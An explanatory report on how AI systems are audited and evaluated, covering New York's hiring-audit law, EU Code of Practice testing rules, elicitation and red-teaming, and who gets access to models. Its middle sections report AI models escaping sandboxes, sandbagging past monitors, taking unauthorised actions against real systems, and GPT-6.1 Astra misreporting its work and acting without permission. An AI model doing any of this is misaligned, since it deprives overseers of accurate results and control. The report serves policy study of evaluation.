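These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. Under the department's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the software's score 49% of the weight and an interview 51% can reasonably conclude that it doesn't need an audit. Outsiders usually can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether a company is exempt or ignoring the law.

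For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Because the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, auditors, software vendors and employers had to decide these questions themselves.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked at the audits that did appear. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The main findings were:

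- 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, or race combined with sex.
- 83% lacked race or sex data for some of the applicants. If the missing applicants had all belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had resembled the other applicants, the figure would have been 28%.
- 54% contained an impact ratio above 1, which the city's formula makes impossible, since it divides by the highest rate. Auditors had interpreted the comparison group in different ways.
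- Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year.

Wright's team had found that 96% of the impact ratios in their reports were above 0.8. That sounds far more reassuring than the finding that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio, but both can be true because each audit contains many ratios. Some audits were of little use regardless of their ratios. In at least one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the real tool treats people.

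The New York State Comptroller then examined enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 published audits as the city department and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one. The department had been relying mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

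Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from outside researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the review could not cover companies that had published none. The department maintained that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because most of the test complaints were misdirected.

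The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations proactively. That may be changing, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), published in late November, reports that a new commissioner is stepping up enforcement with more money and staff. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

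The weak enforcement may have less to do with the formula than with the reliance on employers to publish their own results. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while one that publishes nothing has been unlikely to hear from the department. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Employers there cannot satisfy that duty by publishing a table, but they have no prescribed calculation for checking whether they comply.

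### Could public benchmarks serve as the EU's test?

If the AI Office wanted a fixed test for general-purpose models, it could start with the benchmarks that developers already use. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well these benchmarks match the EU's Code of Practice, which lists 13 model capabilities and nine propensities relevant to systemic risk.

The researchers searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks the companies reported. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Of these, 115,700 came from MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and 58,492 came from BBQ, which tests for social bias. A language model then assigned the questions to the Code's categories, and the researchers checked its labels against those of human experts on a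 sample of 597 questions.

On average, the six benchmarks devoted 61.6% of their relevant questions to the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2% to unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own, so a regulator that built its test from these benchmarks would learn nothing about loss of control.

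The zero covers only six general benchmarks and partly reflects which ones the researchers chose. They left out coding and mathematics tests because these had little direct bearing on safety. They also left out the biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using them. Developers have other specialised tests too, such as the simulated networks on which OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex. So the study shows, as the researchers also say, that the popular public benchmarks are insufficient by themselves.

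A multiple-choice question can test whether a model knows how to copy software between servers, but a tester has to give the model a server and watch it to find out whether it would copy itself. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. These reports support the researchers' concern about what question lists leave out, and show that by 2026 testers were observing such behaviour with other kinds of test.

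### Does an imperfect common test still help?

A fixed test is good at catching failures that are frequent and easy to define. It is also cheap enough to run on every company, and a regulator can repeat it each year to see whether results are improving. It is much worse at finding harms it was not designed to check for.

A method set by rule can also measure the wrong thing consistently. When New York consulted on its rules, one commenter objected that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". A gap between groups may reflect real differences in job-relevant experience, and a tool that produces no gap may still select poorly within every group. The impact ratio can be a reason to investigate a tool, but it cannot show whether the tool discriminates.

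Even a crude common test can be useful if it lets regulators compare companies. If twenty employers used similar tools and nineteen had impact ratios around 0.95, an inspector would have reason to investigate the twentieth, with a ratio of 0.60. The comparison works only if the measurements share the same basis. In New York, auditors chose different data and even different comparison groups, and in China each provider writes its own questions. Both regimes' rules imposed costs on companies without making the results fully comparable.

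Better design could fix part of this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register of audits, a standard machine-readable format and a ban on overwriting old results. For chatbots, a regulator could keep a secret question bank and test every service on a fresh sample from it, while publishing the risk categories and scoring guide to give companies fair notice. The scores would be comparable, but the regulator would have to pay for the bank, renew it and keep it from leaking.

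Software can then make the routine comparisons. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) used a program to check a credit-scoring system against five preset limits. The data passed on sex, with a ratio of 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80, and failed on age, with 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. People had chosen the limits, including the looser one for age.

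A company that has passed the official test may be tempted to stop looking for other dangers. Under the 2024 Chinese document, for example, a provider could spend months raising its score from 85% to 90% on the 31 listed risks and have no required score for self-copying or weapons. A safety team can still use the fixed test, but it needs other methods for dangers the test leaves out.

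## Tests that look for the worst a model can do

Asking a chatbot a fixed list of plainly worded questions, once each, shows how it treats an ordinary user. Someone planning an attack would rephrase a question the model refused, connect the model to hacking tools, leave it running for days and try to remove its safeguards. The companies that build the most capable models therefore try to find the most that a new model could do, either when used by a determined person or when acting on its own.

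Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 are a recent example. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while Mythos has looser ones and organisations have to apply for access.

Testers start with a harm scenario and a proxy task, as in the testing of GPT-5.3-Codex. They look for the obstacle that prevents the harm today, because a model that removes it is especially dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the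 main obstacle to developing new weapons. Textbook questions are somewhat useful for testing CB-1, but testing CB-2 requires tasks that need expert judgement.

### Elicitation

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of ruling out the second explanation. Testers can give the model tools, such as a program for running code, and scaffolding, which is software that divides up the work and checks each step.

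Scaffolding can greatly change a test result. Suppose an attack takes five steps and the model completes each one 70% of the time. It completes all five only 17% of the time (0.7^5). If testers add a program that detects a failed step and has the model retry it once, the success rate rises to 91% for each step and 62% for the whole attack, although the model hasn't changed.

Extra computing time also helps, because the model can reason for longer before it answers, or produce many solutions and submit the best. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on similar tasks, may bring out an ability that no instruction would.

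Refusals also make scores misleadingly low. A model that declines a hacking task scores zero, which a careless tester would mistake for inability. Anthropic can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards.

Models may also underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reported that the model could do this without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, so the result doesn't show that it usually sandbags. Even so, testers can't be sure that a poor score reflects a model's real ability.

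Another week's work might raise almost any score, so a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Testing with people

In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists try to get dangerous help from the model and then judge whether it would have worked. They can spot an answer that sounds right but would fail in a laboratory. Their judgements are hard to repeat, though, and few people have the expertise.

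Anthropic ran an uplift study in virology, a human study with a control group, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card posted on GitHub, reports that the control group earned 27% of the available marks on average, while the group using Mythos Preview as an agent earned 68%. People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6.

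An inspector checking a model against a pass mark would need only the 0.68, but a safety team would also want to know what the remaining 4.3 failures were, because the next model might not make them.

### Testing the safeguards

A company may decide to release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it. The company then has to test the safeguards, both by attacking them and by counting the harmless requests they block.

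Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks can't confirm that. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A new filter that blocks 450 might be more accurate and still catch all 100, or it might be laxer and let 50 of them through. Testers can find out which only by attacking the filter.

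Old attacks are also useful in these tests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that had worked in earlier rounds of testing. It also ran further rounds in which software searched for new ones.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and its thresholds

The next step is to compare the results with the company's thresholds. The figures below come from Help Net Security and from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary that quotes the system card at length.

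| Danger | Test | Result | Anthropic's conclusion at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New biological or chemical weapons | Teams worked on set scenarios with the model, and graders scored their reports | Doing the same work without the model would take an estimated 15 working days (8.4 for Opus 5.5). No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | CB-2 not reached |
| Cyberattacks without human help | Finding 1,829 already published software flaws | 89.6% found (81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off) | Tier 2 not reached |
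| Cyberattacks without human help | 869 exploitation tasks, not all of them solvable | 341 solved | Tier 2 not reached |
| Much faster AI research | Estimate of how far AI has sped up progress | 1.88 times, against a threshold of 2 | Threshold not reached |
| Unsafe behaviour by the model itself | More than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox | The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% (21% for Mythos 5.1) | Risk low |

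Most of the tasks in the last row could be solved only by escaping from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, so a well-behaved model would fail them. A score of 3.1% is therefore better than 21%, but the model still broke out in at least 55 scenarios.

In the biology row, 13 of the 16 people who worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. So did 14 of the 16 who worked on a scenario about rare earths. These answers suggest that the model saved time, but they are people's own impressions, and there was no control group. The low feasibility scores are better evidence about CB-2, because CB-2 concerns expert judgement more than speed. Anthropic also reported that the model cited studies that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

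Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The criticism is fair because, unless a company says in advance which feasibility score, such as 4 or 7 out of 10, would be a warning, its staff may find reasons to discount each new score.

He disputed the conclusion about AI research. The 95% confidence interval around 1.88 ran from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more, so he thought Anthropic could not rule out having crossed the threshold. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Its rule applies where the company "observes or expects" the faster progress, and it based the decision on what it expected of future models.

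Anthropic then released Fable to everyone, with filters that pass blocked requests to an older, less capable model, and gave direct access to Mythos only to organisations it had vetted.

### Why the tests keep changing

ExploitBench, one of the main cyber tests in Anthropic's September system card, was almost saturated by November, meaning the newest model scored close to full marks. In a test of whether it could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because this test also appeared saturated and its targets were simulated.

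Those are good reasons to build a better test, but weaker reasons to treat the model as below the tier in the meantime. A saturated test can't measure how far a model is above the tier's threshold, but it gives no evidence that the model is below it.

The thresholds change as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In June, Anthropic had decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A threshold often needs revising when models come close enough to show that it is vague, but revising it then makes it hard to tell whether a later model is safer or the threshold has moved.

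Comparing companies is harder still. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two months later, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's Tier 2. That tier describes a model that can carry out whole cyber operations by itself, invent new means of attack and keep its foothold as defenders respond. The labels alone don't show whether Mythos 5.2 is less dangerous than Astra or Anthropic set a higher threshold.

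Testers can disagree about the same model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings can be right, because a model may behave better on everyday work and worse in one kind of scenario.

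### What EU law requires of these tests

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing, and the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, explains how to do it. Signatories must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and the limits of what the model can do. A signatory that ran only a fixed set of questions would break this commitment, however well its model scored.

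Appendix 3 of the chapter covers the full evaluation that a company runs before release. Quicker checks during development need not meet its standards. The main requirements are these:

- The tests must have internal validity, meaning that the result is as accurate as possible within the test. Large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping the test questions out of the training data all help.
- They must have external validity, so that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. They must also be reproducible.
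- Elicitation must use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. At the least, testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario, and the tools and software it will probably have in use.
- Companies must test their safeguards under attack, and more thoroughly the more their case for release depends on them.
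- Test teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

The Code also generally requires companies to bring in external evaluators. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

Twenty business days may be too short to meet the elicitation rule. The Code doesn't specify how well equipped a misuser would be, but its rules on protecting models from theft describe one kind of attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a similar group misused a model for three months, it would put in about 650 person-days. Ten testers would put in 200 in 20 business days, and would have to make up the difference with better tools, more computing power or more time.

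### "State of the art" as a legal standard

The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. An investigator therefore can't settle whether a company met this standard by comparing it with its rivals, since all of them might have fallen short.

Suppose the company whose model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks ran that test in March. In May, researchers publish better scaffolding. The AI Office tests the model with it in September, and the model completes 25 tasks. The company's safety staff should treat the September result as urgent, because attackers can use the new scaffolding too. The Code also requires signatories to keep assessing risks after release. But the result doesn't show that the company tested badly in March. To prove that, the AI Office would have to show that techniques available at the time would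 have raised the score.

The AI Office may struggle to identify the best elicitation methods, because companies have reason to keep them private. The best method might be one that only one company knows. But the AI Office can compare the methods that signatories report to it, which no single company can do. As those reports accumulate, it should get better at telling a weak effort from a reasonable one.

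The Code does allow exceptions. A company can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk, or an alternative that it shows to be at least as good. These exceptions will help makers of weaker models most, since simple tests can rule out more of those models' risks.

### When is another test worth the burden?

A safety team can always think of one more test, so a regulator needs a basis for deciding when to stop demanding more tests. EU law provides one, the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable for its purpose, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a Policy Forum article in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) worked out how this principle might apply to AI evaluations. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

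They consider a test suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, relate closely to the harm in question and follow sound measurement practice. A test is necessary, in their view, if no other test provides at least as much information with less burden. Burden includes the cost of building and running the test and how far it intrudes on the company, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model.

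Balance is the hardest of these to judge, because it means weighing the information a test would give against the burden on the provider. The regulator should consider how dangerous the model seems, how confident anyone can be in that estimate, how large the provider is, and how far the provider caused its own difficulties. A company that leaves two weeks for testing before a launch date it chose has little reason to complain about the short deadline.

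An invented example shows why the model's risk matters so much. A simple test costs €50,000 and misses 30% of dangerous models, while a thorough one costs €2 million and misses 10%. Neither flags safe models.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Before testing | After passing the simple test | After passing the thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Leading model | 30% | 11% | 4% |

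The thorough test costs almost €2 million more for either model. It lowers the remaining risk by 0.2 percentage points for the weaker model and by about 7 points for the leading model, so a regulator could reasonably demand it only for the leading model.

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with less burdensome tests and moving to more burdensome ones when the results are unclear or worrying. Their examples are three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval directs the model to the code that contains a planted flaw, so failure is reassuring but success proves little. BountyBench is closer to how professionals work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and provides the strongest statistical evidence, but apparently imposes the greatest burden. Each can be necessary because none provides as much information as another with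 less burden.

This plan will avoid a lot of needless testing of weaker models but much less of the leading ones, because a model that can find nine in ten published flaws is unlikely to fail a test that points to the flaw. For a model like Mythos 5.2, the regulator might as well start with the more expensive tests. A low score on a cheap test is reassuring only if the elicitation was good, so poor elicitation could end the process too early.

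The article gives no formula for the final weighing and describes the choice as a matter of value judgement as well as science. It argues that precaution should count heavily, so testing should continue until evaluators are confident enough in the risk estimate. A company could still challenge a demand as disproportionate, but EU courts allow regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments.

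### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August partly because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August under new safety and security rules, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against misuse.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it said that it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it had misreported its own actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch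 after safety tests* adds that it sometimes continued without asking permission and turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe.

A developer may have good reason to release a model that can break into well-protected systems but hold back one that oversteps its instructions. Filters and restricted access can keep the hacking ability away from many of the people who would abuse it, whereas a tendency to overstep instructions could affect any customer who gives the model a task, including those with no bad intentions.

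The model had also improved in one respect, as it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up before a task was finished. Jain said it was difficult to make a model persistent enough to get past obstacles while keeping it within its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have looked like progress on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

OpenAI applied its own standard, and its decision did not depend on whether it had broken any law. An enforcer with the same results would have needed a rule that the model had broken, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions, and neither the AI Act nor the Code contains such a rule. The Code forbids signatories to proceed with a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria.

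In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. He has a point, since a rival with the same results and a looser standard could have released its model. A regulator could make the decision only if it saw the results in time. Under the Code, the main safety report is due before a model goes on the market, so a company that abandons a model before then may never have to send one. The AI Office might therefore never see test results for the models that worried companies most.

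## Who runs the tests and what access they get

A company's own staff are nearly always the first to see a worrying result. They know the model best and can test versions that outsiders never see, but their employer loses money if they find a reason to delay a release. Outside testers have less to lose from a bad result, but they usually get much less access.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares types of auditor by independence, resources, competence and access. The table below applies similar criteria to five possible testers of an AI model.

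| Tester | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Know the product in detail | Almost everything | Low | Already on the payroll |
| Outside firm hired by the company | Specialists, often in one danger | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the firm wants to be hired again | Quick to hire, and the company pays |
| Certified body | Trained in a set procedure | Set by law | Better, because an authority can withdraw its approval, but the company usually pays | Certification takes time |
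| Government institute | High if it can recruit experts | What companies agree to, plus secret government information | High towards companies, lower towards ministers | Taxpayers pay, and hiring is slow |
| Regulator | Often less than the company's | Can demand it and fine those who refuse | High | Taxpayers pay, and hiring is slow |

A tester's knowledge and access usually matter most in risk management, because an honest tester who misses a danger still leaves the company with false reassurance. In enforcement, the tester's independence matters more, since a company can't be the final judge of whether it broke the law.

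### The Gujarat experiment

Companies pay many of their outside testers, and some of the best evidence on how this affects results comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid. Safeguards required auditors to have relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that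 cost about 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors had probably skipped some measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants, mostly in textiles, and randomly chose 233 for a reformed scheme in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
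- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within days. The auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how accurate they had been.

Under the old scheme, 29% of reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings.

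Under the reformed scheme, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, though their readings still bunched slightly below the limit. Some auditors worked under both schemes at the same time and were more accurate under the reformed one, so the improvement can't be explained by the reformed scheme having better auditors.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the plants then cut their emissions by 28%. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for them. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

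A second part of the experiment tested whether more government inspections would help. Inspectors visited a random half of a larger group of plants an average of 3.1 times a year, and the rest 1.4 times. The regulator issued more than twice as many citations to the plants with extra visits, but it didn't significantly increase costly penalties. In the preliminary results, any fall in pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Extra inspections may achieve little if the regulator doesn't follow them with penalties.

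The reformed audits cost roughly $580 more per plant per year, including the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues valued the avoided pollution at about $7,275 per plant, but stressed that both figures were tentative.

### How far the result applies to AI

J-PAL argues that nearly all third-party auditing has the same conflict of interest and that similar reforms would probably work elsewhere. The conflict certainly exists in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders usually get confidential access through individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can substantially influence when the tests happen, what they cover and what the testers publish. An evaluator who embarrasses one client may find it harder to get access to the next model.

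Re-checking an AI test is harder than re-checking a chimney's emissions, where two engineers using the same equipment should get similar readings. Two honest AI testers might give a model the same 40 hacking tasks and find that it completes 12 in one test and 25 in the other, because one of them gave it better tools. A re-check is therefore good at exposing false results from fixed tests, such as a count of chatbots' disclosures, but in an open-ended test, different results may only reflect a difference in the testers' skill.

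Random re-checks are also less likely to catch an evaluator who runs few tests. A Gujarat team working at its limit made 45 visits a year. If independent engineers repeated a random 20% of visits, the chance that they would repeat none of those 45 was less than 1 in 20,000 (0.8^45). At the same rate, an AI evaluator who tested three models a year would have a 51% chance of having no test repeated (0.8^3). An AI regulator would therefore have to repeat most of the tests, which is expensive but feasible with so few leading models. Random assignment is also less useful when there are few evaluators and many of them have worked for the same companies.

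Duflo and colleagues thought their reform was less applicable to Gujarat's largest plants, whose auditors were mostly big non-profit institutions with reputations to protect. Some AI evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, are more like these institutions than like cut-price audit firms, so invented results are probably a smaller problem in AI than tests that are too short, too narrow or never published. Central payment would help with some of these problems, because testers who don't need the company's money can refuse bad terms, but they would still need a right of access.

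### What other industries do

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU, in areas including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, company accounts and radio devices. For each, they estimated how uncertain the risks were, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how costly it was to check compliance and how sensitive the information was.

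Governments did more of the work themselves where these factors were high and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public officials help develop the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while the government supervises the auditors.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing advanced AI for critical dangers, especially when the tests require sensitive information or access to the model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit companies' governance and most of their security, and run benchmarks that need only the model's answers. The law's purpose alone therefore doesn't determine who should test. A private firm could count a chatbot's disclosures for a regulator, but testing whether a model helps to build a biological weapon requires people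 with security clearance, whether the aim is to impose a fine or to improve a safeguard.

They estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work. Staffing like that of aviation would mean 600 to 900 people, and staffing like that of medical devices 100 to 200, when adjusted to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. They called these figures rough, and the range is too wide to be much help in setting a budget.

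The study describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure whether it works, so it can't prove that governments should copy the pattern. The Boeing 737 MAX is a reason for caution, because the US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft, and one crashed in 2018 and another in 2019.

### The access the EU can demand

The AI Office can use its own staff or appoint outside experts to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the details. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

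Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation allows several kinds of access:

- an API, the channel through which customers' software normally uses a model
- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- the computers that run the model
- the system's state during a conversation, which testers may inspect and change.

The Commission may demand any level of access that the provider's own employees have. Its decision must set a deadline and may set a minimum speed for the service. Speed matters because a test with 16 attempts at each of 40 tasks takes 640 runs, and a company could make the test last 64 days by allowing only ten runs a day.

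The industry association CCIA Europe (2026) objected to the draft in April. It wanted evaluators to work through an API and get deeper access only as a last resort, because source code and weights are among a company's most valuable secrets. It also argued that employee-level access went well beyond comparable EU rules. The worry about secrets is reasonable, since a company can't get back a stolen copy of its model's weights.

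Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argued for strong access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He argued that evaluators who see only a model's answers may be unable to tell whether it is underperforming on purpose, and cited METR's statement that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was not robust to such behaviour. He also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions without safeguards. The final text doesn't mention these versions, but a demand for employee-level access should cover them wherever employees use them.

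How much access is fair depends on what evaluators are testing. They don't need a model's weights to check whether the company has published a summary of its training data, but they may need the weights to find out whether the model is hiding an ability. Article 2 requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

#### Logging

The Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity. Uuk supported this because a company that watched the tests could change the model's behaviour in response or train its next model on the questions.

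CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to drop the power. Logs help a company detect intruders, and the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments and promises of confidentiality instead. Promises of confidentiality would be hard to verify, but a controlled environment might satisfy both sides if the Commission kept the logs there. The company could check them later if it disputed the result.

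#### Who counts as independent

Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert carried out for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert.

Uuk found the draft criteria weaker than those of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the past five years. The criteria also leave out research funding and free computing power, which AI companies often provide to people who study their models. But because so few people are qualified, Uuk would have waived restrictions on past ties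 until August 2028. That is a sensible compromise, since a strict rule now might exclude most of them.

| Issue | What commenters wanted in April | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | CCIA Europe: API first, the rest as a last resort | Keeps every kind of access, up to employee level |
| Logging | CCIA Europe: drop the power. Uuk: keep it | Keeps it, but only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality |
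| Challenging an expert | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | Providers may submit reasoned observations, and the Commission decides |
| Declaring interests | Uuk: compulsory and public, covering three years | Compulsory |
| Later jobs with providers | Uuk: a 12-month ban | No ban in the articles on experts |
| Experts from the scientific panel | CCIA Europe: no direct appointment | The Commission may appoint them directly |

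For other experts, Article 4 generally requires an open call, from which the Commission can build a standing list.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Most outside testing in the EU happens without any order from the AI Office. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, alongside their own tests. A signatory that can't find a suitable evaluator after an early search may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty in its safety margin.

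The Code also exempts a model that is "similarly safe" to, or safer than, a reference model that the company understands well. Broadly, the new model must pose no materially different risks and score no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and the company must not know of any change that would make it more dangerous. This means companies don't have to pay for a full outside test of every small update. A model that sets new records in hacking shouldn't qualify for the exemption in cybersecurity, so the exemption shouldn't cover the models that most need testing.

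This still depends on the company's judgement, and small increases add up. If a company compared each update only with the previous one and treated a one-point rise as measurement error, the score could rise ten points over ten updates without an outside test. The company should compare each update with the last model that outsiders tested.

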